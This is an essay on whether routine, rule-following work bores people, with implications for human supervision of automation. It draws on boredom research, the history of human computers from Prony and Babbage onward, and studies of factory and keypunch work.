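# Routine work, boredom and human supervision of automated systems

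## The claim that routine work bores people, and how it can be tested

Human supervision of automated systems means watching a machine carry out a task, and correcting it or taking over when it goes wrong. Airline pilots do this with an autopilot for much of a flight. Programmers now do it with AI agents, which use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks in many steps with little human input. Employers, regulators and engineers often treat the supervisor as a safeguard, so it matters whether people are good at supervising.

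There is an old suspicion that they are not. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people the monitoring, which they do badly. The popular version of the worry runs in three steps:

1. A task reduced to rules bores the person doing it.
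2. A bored person attends less.
3. So a person left to oversee automated routine will oversee it badly, unless given something else to do.

Parts of this argument may well be true, but it needs a further premise, that watching a routine is at least as dull as doing it. Even if following rules bores people and boredom makes them less attentive, this doesn't show that overseers will be bored, because overseeing a routine is a different task from performing it. Someone who watches software add columns of figures has less to do than someone who adds them. She may be more bored for that reason, or less bored because she is free to think about other things. The proposed remedy is also doubtful, since giving an overseer something else to do might keep her alert but might also distract her from the machine.

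Stephen Wolfram, founder of the software company Wolfram Research, has made a related argument more recently. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) divided work into goals and their execution. He argued that machines can execute more and more, but someone has to decide what they should be trying to do. He saw no path to automating that decision, because people's goals come from their biology, culture and personal histories. *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (Wolfram, 2023), written after the release of ChatGPT, returns to this point and adds an argument from what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many systems the only way to find out what they will do is to go through all the steps. If so, no automation can cover every situation in advance, something unplanned will always turn up, and somebody will have to choose what to do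 about it.

That argument is about who should do what, and doesn't show that anyone is bored. Wolfram comes closest when he remarks that people enjoy pastimes while they are hard and replace them with something at a higher level once they get "too easy". But people choose their pastimes and can drop them, which is rarely true of a job. The division between goals and execution also leaves no obvious place for people who supervise the system, although Wolfram expects such people to exist. He thought the new jobs ChatGPT would create would include managing, analysing and validating the text it produced. His own premise gives a reason for these jobs, because if nobody can work out beforehand what a system will do, someone should check what it did. Psychologists would need to study whether the people doing this work stay interested.

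### What counts as routine

In ordinary speech, "routine" means something close to "dull", which would make the claim that routine work bores people true by definition. Economists use the word more narrowly. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line fits, since the procedure never varies and a programmer can write all of it down. Driving through city traffic did not fit in 2003, because nobody could state the rules drivers follow, even though most adults manage it without much trouble. The economists apply the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation, "We can know more than we can tell," to such tasks.

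This definition is useful because it doesn't include how a task feels, so the claim that routine work is boring could turn out to be false. Knitting from a pattern, for example, follows explicit rules, and people do it for pleasure.

The steel-line example is also a watching job. A machine can compare a reading with a limit as well as a person can. Once it does, the human watcher is left with whatever nobody has written a rule for, such as noticing that the line sounds wrong.

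Autor and colleagues used the definition to follow the American labour market from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work, especially in industries that were computerising quickly, and spent more of their time on problem-solving and communication. Much of the change happened within occupations. For example, a computer took over a bookkeeper's calculations, and she spent more of her day on the discrepancies. These data show what people did at work, but not whether they found the new mix of tasks more interesting.

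The definition is partly out of date, because machines now do many things that are not routine in the economists' sense. In 2003 a programmer had to spell out instructions before a computer could do a job, and the economists mention neural networks only as a technology under development. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Wolfram describes ChatGPT as a system that its makers adjusted until its output resembled human writing, without designing each step. A person who supervises an AI agent may be watching work that was never routine for the people who used to do it, so an argument that starts from rule-following may not apply to her.

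### What boredom is, and what it is not

Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012), in *The Unengaged Mind*, define boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity." They then restate this in terms of attention, saying that a bored person cannot focus on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would require, dwells on that inability, and blames her situation for it.

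An observer can mistake several other states for boredom. One is fatigue, which *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* describes as an unpleasant sensation brought on by exertion. Boredom needs no exertion, so a well-rested person can feel it within minutes of starting work. The two do occur together, and *Same Same but Different* (Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli, 2022) suggests that this is because a tired person has the energy for fewer activities and is therefore less likely to find one that appeals to her. Evidence that an overseer was tired therefore does not rule out that she was also bored.

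Low effort is a behavior, and people can put little effort into their work and still be happy. Nor does effort alone determine how tired people get. Across the four studies in *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, people with more interest in mathematics put slightly more effort into mental tasks (a correlation of 0.11) and, in the studies that measured fatigue, felt less of it (−0.17). These correlations are small, but their opposite signs would be odd if effort were the only cause of fatigue.

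Dissatisfaction is a negative judgement of a job as a whole, including the pay, the hours and the boss. A surgeon may resent her hospital but never be bored while operating. Apathy is also different from boredom, because an apathetic person has lost interest in nearly everything, while Wolff and colleagues stress that a bored person badly wants to be doing something else.

There is a catch in the attention-based definition. If being bored partly consists in failing to engage one's attention, then "a bored person attends less" is close to a truism, and boredom cannot very well explain the lapse. Wolff and colleagues get round this by leaving attention out. On their account people are bored when a situation makes poor use of their abilities and when everything turns out just as rewarding as they expected, so that nothing surprises them. Wandering attention is then a consequence of boredom,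 and a useful one, because it sends a person off to look for something better. (Useful in general, that is. They mention flying an aeroplane as an exception.)

This makes the second step of the claim falsifiable again. Wolff and colleagues cite a large literature that links boredom with lapses of attention, and add unpublished data of their own. Forty people spent eighteen one-minute rounds judging which way a cloud of dots was drifting, though the dots moved at random. Greater boredom was correlated with more time spent looking at a timer in the corner of the screen (r = 0.32, p = 0.045). This is consistent with the link, but the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a correlation cannot show whether the boredom or the looking away came first.

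### Two theories of why rule-following bores

According to Westgate and Wilson (2018), in *Boring thoughts and bored minds*, boredom has two separate causes, and either is enough. One is a mismatch between what a task demands and what the person can bring to it, so a task can be boring because it is too easy to hold the mind or too hard to follow. The other is a lack of meaning, which here means only that the task serves no goal the person currently has.

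Their evidence includes ratings from 1,364 people across fourteen studies, in which difficulty concentrating and lack of meaning each independently predicted boredom. In one test, people ran a simulated air-traffic-control task for ten minutes. Those who found it too easy or too hard were the most bored, while frustration rose with difficulty. This difference suggests that people weren't using "bored" as a general word for disliking the task.

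Kurzban's theory addresses why thinking hard feels unpleasant and why people get worse at a mental task as they go on. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, propose that people keep a running estimate of what a task is worth compared with what else they could do with the same mental capacity, and that the feeling of effort reflects this comparison. A common alternative explanation is that some mental resource runs down. *Inattention over time-on-task* summarises the theory as holding that the value of staying with one task usually falls over time while the value of the alternatives rises. On this account, boredom signals that staying is becoming less worthwhile compared with the alternatives, and people then shift their attention elsewhere.

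A clerk checking suppliers' invoices, for example, compares the price and quantity on each one with the purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived, checks the tax, and then approves the invoice or sets it aside. Every step follows a rule, and she might be bored by eleven o'clock. On Westgate and Wilson's account, she would be bored because the work is too easy for her or because she doesn't see the point of it. On Kurzban's account, she would be bored because she could get more from looking at her phone than from checking the next invoice.

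The theories predict different effects on her boredom when something in her day changes. If her manager bans phones, she loses her most tempting alternative, so by Kurzban's account she should be less bored, although she can still daydream. Westgate and Wilson would expect little change, because the work is as easy and as pointless as before.

If the manager gives the clerk harder invoices, with foreign currencies and part-deliveries, Westgate and Wilson's model predicts that her boredom will fall until the work becomes too hard for her, and then rise again. Under Kurzban's model, she should feel a stronger pull to stop unless the harder invoices are also worth more to her. *Feeling the force*, a study of mental effort over a simulated workday, explains that a harder task leaves less room for daydreaming alongside it, so she gives up more with every minute she works on it. A bonus for each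 error she catches would be a poor test, because an improvement would fit either theory.

The contrast is imperfect because Kurzban's theory is primarily about effort. A harder invoice might leave the clerk both less bored and more reluctant. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) discuss this tension, in which people often give up money or time to avoid mental effort but also dislike having nothing to engage their minds. *When do we experience effort?* opposes the cost theory outright, rejecting the idea that the experience of effort is a signal of costs.

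Under both theories, rules alone don't bore anyone. Checking invoices may absorb a trainee in her first week, when the work challenges her and she wants to prove herself. Whether the same work bores her a year later depends on her skill, what she thinks the checking is for, and what else she could be doing.

### Doing, watching and directing

Suppose the firm now buys software that checks invoices. The clerk could then have any of three roles. She is *doing* if she still checks invoices herself, *watching* if she monitors the software while it checks them, and *directing* if she decides what the software should look for, which suppliers need closer scrutiny and how to handle doubtful cases. Doing and directing correspond to Wolfram's execution and goals. Most jobs mix these roles, and people move between them within an hour.

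Watching may be the dullest, because it usually demands less than doing. On Westgate and Wilson's account, that worsens the mismatch for anyone who already found the work too easy. Watching also leaves more of the mind free for other things. Wolff and colleagues give monitoring a flight display as a typical case of under-used abilities. They also cite an experiment that recorded electrical activity in the brain while people either had to respond actively to learn whether they would get a reward or simply waited to see. The signal that marks a surprise about reward appeared only when people were active, and the ones who waited reported being bored. The experimenters had not set out to study boredom, so this result is only suggestive. Directing can be dull too, since it formally includes tasks such as renewing the same settings every quarter.

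Engineers and lawyers use another pair of terms for the person's role. With a *human in the loop*, a system cannot act, or cannot finish, without a person's decision. For example, software checks an invoice, but no money moves until a clerk approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. In this case, the software pays the invoice, and the clerk watches the payments on a screen and can stop one. Wolfram expects people to be out of the loop entirely for many decisions because they will come "too quickly and in numbers too large".

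The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's powers, not her engagement, meaning the attention and effort she gives to the content of the work. A clerk in the loop can approve four hundred invoices without reading any of them, while one on the loop may be studying every payment. Requiring a decision on each item ensures that the clerk acts on it, but if she only checks that the totals match and clicks, the firm has created a new routine task for a person.

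### Boredom, tired attention or a sensible saving

One afternoon the clerk, who now checks the software's decisions, approves a fraudulent invoice that the software had passed. She may have been bored, and her mind may have wandered to something she would rather have been doing. She may have been trying to concentrate but been too mentally tired to keep it up. Or she may have reasonably decided that close checking wasn't worth the trouble.

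Some invented figures show how reasonable that can be. A full check is worth making when

*p × d × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that an invoice the software has passed is bad, *d* the chance that she would catch it, *L* the loss if she didn't, and *c* the cost of the check. Say that a check takes $1.50 of her time, that a bad invoice costs the firm $200, and that she catches nine bad invoices in ten when she looks properly. If the software lets through one bad invoice in a thousand, checking saves 18 cents per invoice and costs $1.50, so she should skip it. If it lets through one in fifty, checking saves $3.60, and she should check. The break-even point is about one in 120.

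Researchers call it automation complacency when people check a system too little because it has usually been right. Whether someone checked too little depends on numbers like these, and one missed fraud doesn't prove it. But this reasoning has two weak points. First, the clerk learns how often the software errs mainly by checking it, so once she stops, she may not notice that it has got worse. Second, the $200 is the firm's money, but she is the one who has to do the tedious checking, so she may check much less than her employer would want.

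Tired attention is the hardest of the three to define because researchers disagree about what tires. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* contrasts theories in which a limited resource runs low with theories in which people withdraw effort because something else looks more rewarding. There is a similar dispute about the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* reports that some researchers attribute it to too little mental work, which lets attention drift, and others to work that is too demanding to keep up. If Kurzban is right, much of what people call tiredness is itself a way of saving effort. To keep the explanations separate, "tired attention" has to mean only a loss of capacity that a person cannot restore just by wanting to.

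With that meaning, the three explanations lead to different expectations about what would bring the clerk's attention back.

| Change | If she was bored | If her attention was tired | If she was saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rest, then the same work | Brief relief at best | She recovers | No change |
| A new and interesting task, with no rest | Attention returns | She still does poorly | Depends on what is at stake in it |
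| More varied invoices, same error rate | Attention improves | Little change, or worse | No change |
| She learns that the software errs more often | Some improvement, if checking now seems to matter | Little change | She checks more at once |

Experimenters already use a version of the test with a new task. Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues (2022), in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect*, describe a design in which people do either a demanding task or an easy control task, and then everyone does a second demanding task. People generally do worse on the second task if the first was demanding. Tired attention would produce this result, but people who were bored or annoyed by the first task might also put less effort into the second. The second task therefore needs to be one that people would like to do.

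The easiest test is to ask people how they felt. This is worth doing because their answers can distinguish someone who was desperate to get away from someone who saw no need to look. But Wolff and colleagues suggest that boredom can redirect behaviour before a person notices that she is bored. If they are right, a clerk who sincerely denies having been bored may still have been, and an investigator has to go by what the clerk did when the work changed.

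## Human computers, 1790s to 1940s

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Observatories, insurers and governments employed computers to produce tables of figures. Managers divided the work into steps so simple that machines could eventually do many of them, so if following rules bores people, the work should have bored the computers.

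This way of dividing work owes a lot to Adam Smith's description of a pin factory in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Smith reported that ten men who split pin-making between them could make about 48,000 pins a day, while a man working alone might not make twenty. He thought dividing work could sharpen the mind, because someone who attends to one thing all day is likely to find an easier way of doing it. His example was a boy who had to open and shut a valve on a steam engine, and who tied it to another part of the machine with a string so that he could go and play.

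Late in *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith warns that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. This dullness of mind is different from boredom, since a man could stop thinking without missing it.

### Prony's three tiers

In the 1790s the French government wanted new tables of logarithms, which let people replace a multiplication with an addition, to suit its new decimal division of the circle. It gave the job to the engineer Gaspard de Prony, who soon realised that he would not live long enough to finish by the usual methods. As Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, told the story in 1824, he opened a copy of Smith's book at random in a bookshop, found the chapter on pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. He divided his staff into three groups:

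- Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into figures and wrote the top line of each worksheet.
- Seventy or eighty others filled in the remaining ninety-nine lines. They needed only to be able to add, subtract and write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day.

The mathematicians directed the work, the people at the bottom carried it out, and the middle group did some of both, as well as some checking. Prony had everything calculated twice, and Babbage, the English mathematician who later tried to mechanise the work, described the middle group comparing the two sets of results.

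### A table made by adding

The bottom group could manage with so little arithmetic because of the method of differences. Take the formula *x*² + *x* + 41, which Babbage used to try out a machine. Calculating each value directly requires a multiplication. But the gap between one value and the next is

[(*x* + 1)² + (*x* + 1) + 41] − [*x*² + *x* + 41] = 2*x* + 2

and this gap grows by exactly 2 at every step. Someone who has the top line of the table below can therefore fill in the rest by adding.

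| *x* | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

Without needing to know the formula, the worker adds the value and first difference from the line above to get each new value, then adds 2 to that first difference to get the next one. The last value is 61 + 10 = 71, which equals 5² + 5 + 41.

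Logarithms don't follow a formula of this kind exactly, but a longer formula comes very close over a short stretch. The longer formula needs more columns, and by Babbage's account the largest table had five orders of differences. The small errors build up, so the middle group supplied new starting numbers every two hundred steps.

In this kind of work, a lapse of attention can make every later value wrong. Suppose that a worker writes 7 instead of 6 as the first difference in the third line. The next three values come out as 54, 63 and 74 instead of 53, 61 and 71, and the error grows with each line. A supervisor can easily catch it without watching anyone work, by comparing the last line with a value calculated separately. Babbage proposed to check his machine's pages in this way.

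### What Babbage concluded from the lowest tier

Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came particularly from the people with "the most limited intelligence", who led an almost automatic existence. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017), the historian Lorraine Daston writes that Babbage repeated this remark "like a refrain". If people who hardly thought did the sums best, the sums didn't require thought, and a machine could do them.

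In 1821 Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two sets of results that human computers had calculated separately, and the discrepancies dismayed Babbage so much that he wished aloud that steam had done the work. In *Automatic Computation*, Swade warns against treating errors as Babbage's main motive for wanting a calculating engine, since his early papers are mostly about the new mathematics it would make possible. Babbage was also interested in cost, and argued in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* that dividing mental labour allows an employer to buy only as much skill as each step requires.

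In an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, Babbage estimated that his Difference Engine would cut Prony's staff from ninety-six to twelve. Until he perfected the printing mechanism, people would still have to copy down the figures. In a trial, a friend wrote faster than the machine at first, but the machine caught up once the numbers reached four digits. Babbage doubted that many people could keep pace with it for hours. His plan therefore left people, at least temporarily, with a job they were likely to do worse as the day went on.

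Prony gave no counts of errors. Nearly everyone in the bottom group knew nothing of the theory behind the work, so most of the error-free sheets would have come from such people in any case. He also seems to have remembered the project as going better than it did. Peaucelle went through the archives for *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) and found that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators had produced the main tables by March 1795. Prony's office then recalculated them to find the mistakes, which took until early 1798. Prony claimed that his staff had calculated a shorter set of tables in nine days without error, but Peaucelle estimates that the whole job took about five weeks.

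Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, cites a 1795 report that also gives the number of computers as fifteen, and their combined output as 600 results a day, or forty each. If a result was one line with five orders of differences, each person did about 200 additions a day, far fewer than Prony remembered. Roegel also concludes from the manuscripts that Prony's instructions left a great deal unspecified. If so, the work was less routine than Prony believed, and someone who followed the instructions mechanically might have got stuck.

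The astronomer Francis Baily, whom Daston quotes, drew a different conclusion about dull work from Babbage's. He recommended Babbage's engine in 1823 because it was hard to keep human computers' attention on "dull and tedious repetition". Prony thought that simple minds did simple work best, but Baily thought anyone would find it hard to keep their attention on such work. They could both be right if people differ in how much monotony they can tolerate.

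### What the machines left for people to do

Babbage never finished his engine, and calculating machines began to spread only in the 1870s. Insurers were the main early buyers, and they complained that the machines broke down and took considerable dexterity to operate. Daston told Gross in *An interview with Lorraine Daston* that Prudential had a workshop for repairing them. By the 1910s, machines were standard in insurance offices, census bureaus and railway administrations.

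Calculating machines changed everyone's job at the British Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for navigators, when they arrived around 1930. Before then, the superintendent could tell one computer to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished pages four or five months later. Afterwards, six or seven people did the job, following 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work for the machines took up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The machines had taken over the arithmetic, the operators had narrower jobs than the old computer, and the planning had moved to the superintendent, Leslie Comrie, who seems to have enjoyed it. In a letter that Daston quotes, he asked for relief from administration so that he could "exploit methods" and devise better arrangements of the computations.

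The operators' work was still demanding. In 1931 the psychologists Lahy and Korngold published a study of women who used calculating machines at a French railway, intended to help select suitable operators. Each calculation took sixteen steps, from inserting the paper to clearing the numbers. The movements became automatic with practice, but the operator still had to check the machine, the names and the figures continually. The psychologists concluded that nobody could sustain that level of attention for long without rest. Even Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts at another French railway and was obsessed with efficiency, limited his card punchers to six and a half hours and 300 cards a day, for only fourteen consecutive days a month.

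Psychologists of the period also used arithmetic in the laboratory to study mental fatigue. Daston recounts that as subjects tired, their attention fluctuated wildly, their minds wandered, they made more errors, and they increasingly dreaded the task.

Daston argues that calculating machines moved the mental burden from some people to others and worsened the strain on attention. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because she cites no measurements of the same people working with and without a machine. Comrie's predecessor, Philip Cowell, thought that no one could do more than five hours of really hard work by hand, and Bolle asked his punchers to work longer than that. But these are two managers' opinions about different tasks, so they don't show that machine work was easier.

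Employers treated this as tiredness and shortened the hours, but it may have been boredom. Telling the two apart would have required comparing the effect of a rest with that of a more interesting task, and Daston reports no such trial. She does point out that a typist could keep typing while her mind wandered, but a calculating-machine operator had to concentrate. The operator's work was repetitive but needed close attention to avoid errors, so it may have been both boring and tiring.

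### Turing on drudgery

In his 1946 proposal for an electronic computer, the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that making up "instruction tables", as he called programs, should be fascinating work. He saw no real danger of it becoming drudgery, because any part that became mechanical could be given to the machine.

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, Turing divided the people around the computer into masters, who would write its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards and repair it. He expected the machine to take over from both in time. Once a master's technique became stereotyped, somebody could write instructions for the machine to carry it out. But Turing suspected that the masters might refuse to let the machine take their jobs, surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish".

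Much like Smith's boy with the string, Turing's programmer hands a dull task to the machine and is then free to do something else. The boy went off to play, but an employee has to take whatever work is left. Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, says that when electronic machines arrived, human computers took other jobs, such as operating the machines or checking programs by recalculating the results. Redoing the machine's sums to check them is still drudgery. An expert's resistance to automation doesn't show that she finds her work interesting, since she may simply need the salary.

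### What the computers themselves felt

Smith, Prony, Babbage, Baily and Turing were writing about dull work that other people did or would do. There is very little testimony from the computers themselves. The most direct complaint dates from 1837, when British computers rebelled against working an extra hour a day to finish calculations for Halley's Comet. They protested that their normal hours were enough for such "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Daston takes the words from one man's letter to the Admiralty. "Tedious" suggests boredom, though people disputing overtime have good reason to stress how unpleasant their work is.

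Other computers remembered the job differently. Edwin Dunkin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and worked from eight in the morning to eight at night. He recalled being nervous at first and then pleased when older computers complimented him. His father William, also a computer, regretted to the end of his life that he had to leave home working for an office, but he minded the loss of independence rather than the calculations. Simon Newcomb, who computed for the American *Nautical Almanac* and could mostly choose his own hours, called the job his "birth into the world of sweetness and light". However, Newcomb became a prominent astronomer and Edwin Dunkin became president of the Royal Astronomical Society, so both looked back on calculation as the start of a successful career. Many of the teenagers who computed at Greenwich soon left, and they are the most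 likely to have been bored.

Nobody recorded whether Prony's workers were bored, and the only account of their experience is his own. He recalled with satisfaction that many of them had found refuge in his workshop from the politics of the Revolution. If he was right, a day of doing additions served a goal that mattered a great deal to them, and they had one less reason to be bored on Westgate and Wilson's theory.

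The Mathematical Tables Project, an American work-relief scheme during the Depression, used hand methods to employ as many people as possible. Grier mentions that some of its computers "thwarted the computations". They may have been bored, but they may also have resented the scheme or found the arithmetic too hard, since most knew little of it. Daston describes the recruitment, hours and duties of the women who ran the machines at the *Nautical Almanac* and the French railways, but quotes none of them on what the work was like.

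## Repetitive work in factories and keypunch rooms

Hardly anyone asked the human computers what they thought of their work, but Hugo Münsterberg, a German psychologist at Harvard, did ask factory workers about theirs. In each large factory he visited, he looked for the job that seemed most tiresome to an outsider and talked frankly with the person doing it. He reported in *Psychology and Industrial Efficiency* (1913) that these workers usually told him they found the work interesting.

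One woman had spent twelve years wrapping light bulbs in tissue paper, about 13,000 of them a day. Münsterberg timed her at 25 bulbs in 42 seconds. At that pace, the wrapping alone would take six hours a day. She said she was always wondering how many boxes she could fill before the next break. She also said the work varied continually, because sometimes she picked up a bulb differently, the packing went less smoothly, or she felt fresher than usual.

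In a machine works, Münsterberg picked out a man who had fed metal strips into an automatic hole-cutting machine for fourteen years. The man made some 34,000 identical movements a day and could stop the machine with a lever if a strip was out of place. Münsterberg assumed that the movements had become automatic and left the man free to think about other things. The man said he still had to keep his mind on the job because he was paid by the thousand holes. He also said that he enjoyed the work and had come to like it more over the years.

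Münsterberg met other workers whose jobs seemed varied but who complained bitterly of monotony. He concluded that the feeling depends much less on the work than on the person.

His evidence for this is thin. People who hated wrapping light bulbs would probably have left long before their twelfth year, so he was likely to meet the ones who didn't mind. Some may also have been reluctant to complain to a professor visiting their employer. But even one worker who truly enjoys such a job refutes the claim that routine bores everybody. The woman and the man were alike in temperament, but both were also racing to meet a target, whether boxes filled before the break or thousands of strips. Their interest may have come from the target rather than from the bulbs or the strips.

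Münsterberg tried to find out what distinguishes people who tolerate repetition. He read lists of words to more than four hundred Harvard students. Around half the words in a list were similar, in that they belonged to one category, such as flowers or cities, and the students had to judge without counting whether these words were in the majority. He also asked them whether they liked repetition in their meals, walks and work. Students who overestimated the number of similar words tended to welcome repetition, while those who underestimated the number tended to hate it. Münsterberg had expected the opposite, because he thought people with an eye for small differences would see variety that others missed and so mind repetition least.

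His explanation was that some people are briefly unable to take in the same impression twice in a row. They have to force themselves to attend to each item in a uniform series, and they call this monotony. For other people, the first impression makes the next one easier to take in. Münsterberg suggested that employers could use tests of this kind to select people for repetitive jobs, and that complaints of monotony would then disappear. But he gave no figure for the strength of the relationship, and a student's breakfast preferences may be a poor predictor of how he would cope with twelve years of working with light bulbs.

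### Measuring boredom over a shift

British psychologists took up the question after the First World War, when the government's Industrial Fatigue Research Board sent investigators into factories. Stanley Wyatt studied repetitive work for about a decade, from Wyatt and Fraser's *The comparative effects of variety and uniformity in work* (1928) to Wyatt and Langdon's *Fatigue and boredom in repetitive work* (1937). His best-known report is *The Effects of Monotony in Work*, published with Fraser and Stock in 1929.

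The investigators recorded how much each worker produced in successive short periods of a shift, and asked the workers about their boredom. Those who said they were bored slowed down around the middle of the morning or afternoon spell, worked less steadily, and sped up again towards the end.

This pattern helps to separate boredom from tiredness. If the workers had been tiring, they should have been slowest at the end. A worker who speeds up shortly before lunch evidently still has energy in reserve. The pattern doesn't separate boredom from a sensible saving of effort, since a worker who is pacing herself may also slow down in the middle and then hurry to make up her total. The workers' own reports of boredom make it the more likely explanation.

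Wyatt and his colleagues found, as Münsterberg had, that people doing the same job differed a great deal in how bored they were. Workers who did better on intelligence tests tended to be more bored. This fits Prony's remark about his best calculators, although Prony was talking about errors, not boredom.

They also found that the type of repetitive job mattered. Work that people could do automatically left them free to chat or daydream, and work that needed all their attention kept them occupied. The worst jobs were in between, needing too much attention for a worker to think about anything else but not enough to absorb her. Much machine-minding is like this. Thackray came to a similar view about stress in a much later review, *The Stress of Boredom and Monotony*. He found little evidence that monotony alone is stressful, but thought it could be when combined with a need to stay alert.

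According to Wyatt's team, boredom was less likely when workers changed tasks from time to time, though very frequent changes disrupted their rhythm. It was also less likely when they had rest breaks, sat close enough to others to talk, were paid by the piece rather than by the hour, or got the work in separate batches rather than as an endless supply. The last two conditions resemble what Münsterberg's workers did when they gave themselves something to finish. None of these changes makes the task itself less routine. A woman folding handkerchiefs follows the same rules whether they come in batches of ten dozen or in an endless supply.

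### Scoring a job

By the 1970s, American psychologists wanted to measure how motivating a job was, so that employers would know what to change. The most influential answer came from Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*. According to their job characteristics model, people are motivated when three conditions are met: they find the work worthwhile, they feel personally responsible for the result, and they learn that they have done well.

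Hackman and Oldham traced these experiences to five features of a job. Their earlier report, *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (1974), provided a questionnaire for rating each feature from 1 to 7. The ratings below are invented and describe the job of the clerk from the first section who checks invoices by hand. At first, she takes whatever invoices arrive in her tray, follows a manual, and never hears what happens to them. Her manager then gives her a set of suppliers to look after, lets her plan her week and settle disputes by phone, and sends her a monthly list of the payments that went wrong.

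| Feature | What it means | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job uses a range of skills | 2 | 4 |
| Task identity | She completes a whole piece of work with a visible result | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | The result matters to other people | 5 | 6 |
| Autonomy | She decides when and how to do the work | 2 | 5 |
| Feedback | Doing the work shows her how well she is doing it | 2 | 5 |

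The first three features all contribute to making work seem worthwhile, so the model averages them. It then multiplies the average by the other two:

*score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback*

Before the change, the clerk's job scores (2 + 2 + 5) / 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Afterwards it scores (4 + 5 + 6) / 3 × 5 × 5 = 125. Possible scores range from 1 to 343.

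Because the formula multiplies by autonomy and feedback, these affect the score far more than the other features do. Raising only skill variety from 2 to 7 would increase the original job's score from 12 to about 19, while raising only autonomy from 2 to 7 would increase it to 42. Raising skill variety, task identity and task significance all to 7 would still bring the score to only 28, because the clerk would have little say in how she worked and little idea whether she was getting it right.

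In Hackman and Oldham's formula, a job rated 7 on everything except skill variety, which is rated 1, scores 245. If autonomy is rated 1 instead, the job scores 49. High significance can compensate for low variety. Hackman and Oldham give the example of people who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes, who are more likely to find their work meaningful than people who fill boxes with paper clips. Nothing in the formula compensates for a lack of autonomy or feedback.

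A rise from 12 to 125 doesn't mean that the clerk is ten times as motivated, because the ratio depends on how the scale is numbered. If the questionnaire had run from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the same answers would have given scores of 2 and 64, a thirty-two-fold increase. Multiplying the ratings is also open to doubt, since Fried and Ferris reviewed the research in 1987 and found that adding up the five ratings predicted people's reactions at least as well.

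Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The score correlated 0.48 with motivation and 0.58 with satisfaction with opportunities for growth. It correlated more weakly with measures that someone other than the employee had recorded, at 0.24 for managers' ratings of performance and −0.25 for days of absence. Hackman and Oldham acknowledge that one reason may be that the same people rated their jobs and reported their feelings, so a cheerful person might have given high marks for both. But they also found that employees and outside observers largely agreed about what a job was like (a median correlation of 0.65), so the ratings didn't just reflect mood.

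Motivation here means feeling good about doing the job well and bad about doing it poorly. This is not quite the same as finding the job interesting. A nurse might care intensely about counting pills correctly and still find the counting boring.

The model also allows for differences between people. Hackman and Oldham expected a more demanding job to appeal mainly to those who want to learn and develop at work. Several earlier studies supported this, though others did not. They mention research from 1965 in which workers with more complex jobs were more satisfied if their factory was in a small town, but less satisfied if it was in a city.

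### The keypunch operators at Travelers

Finding out whether changing a job changes how people feel about it requires actually changing one, because a correlation can't show this. Hackman and Oldham changed a job at the insurance company Travelers, working with two consultants, Robert Janson and Kenneth Purdy. They described the trial in *A new strategy for job enrichment*, a 1974 Yale report that the *California Management Review* published in 1975.

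Keypunch operators typed information from paper forms onto punched cards that a computer could read. At Travelers, 98 people did this work or checked it by typing it again. Clerks handed out the forms in batches meant to last about an hour, and the operators had instructions to copy the forms exactly, even when they contained obvious errors. After an operator finished a batch, she usually heard no more about it. In the model's terms, her job had almost no variety, identity, autonomy or feedback.

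The researchers changed several things:

- Each operator took over the work of particular departments, instead of getting batches at random.
- She dealt with those departments directly when a form was unclear.
- She could correct obvious errors, and plan her own day.
- The computer staff returned faulty cards to the operator who had punched them, and she put them right.
- A weekly printout of her errors and output went to her, and not only to her supervisor.

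She still spent most of the day punching cards, but she now also did some of the work that had belonged to the clerks and supervisors, including a little directing, in the sense used in the first section.

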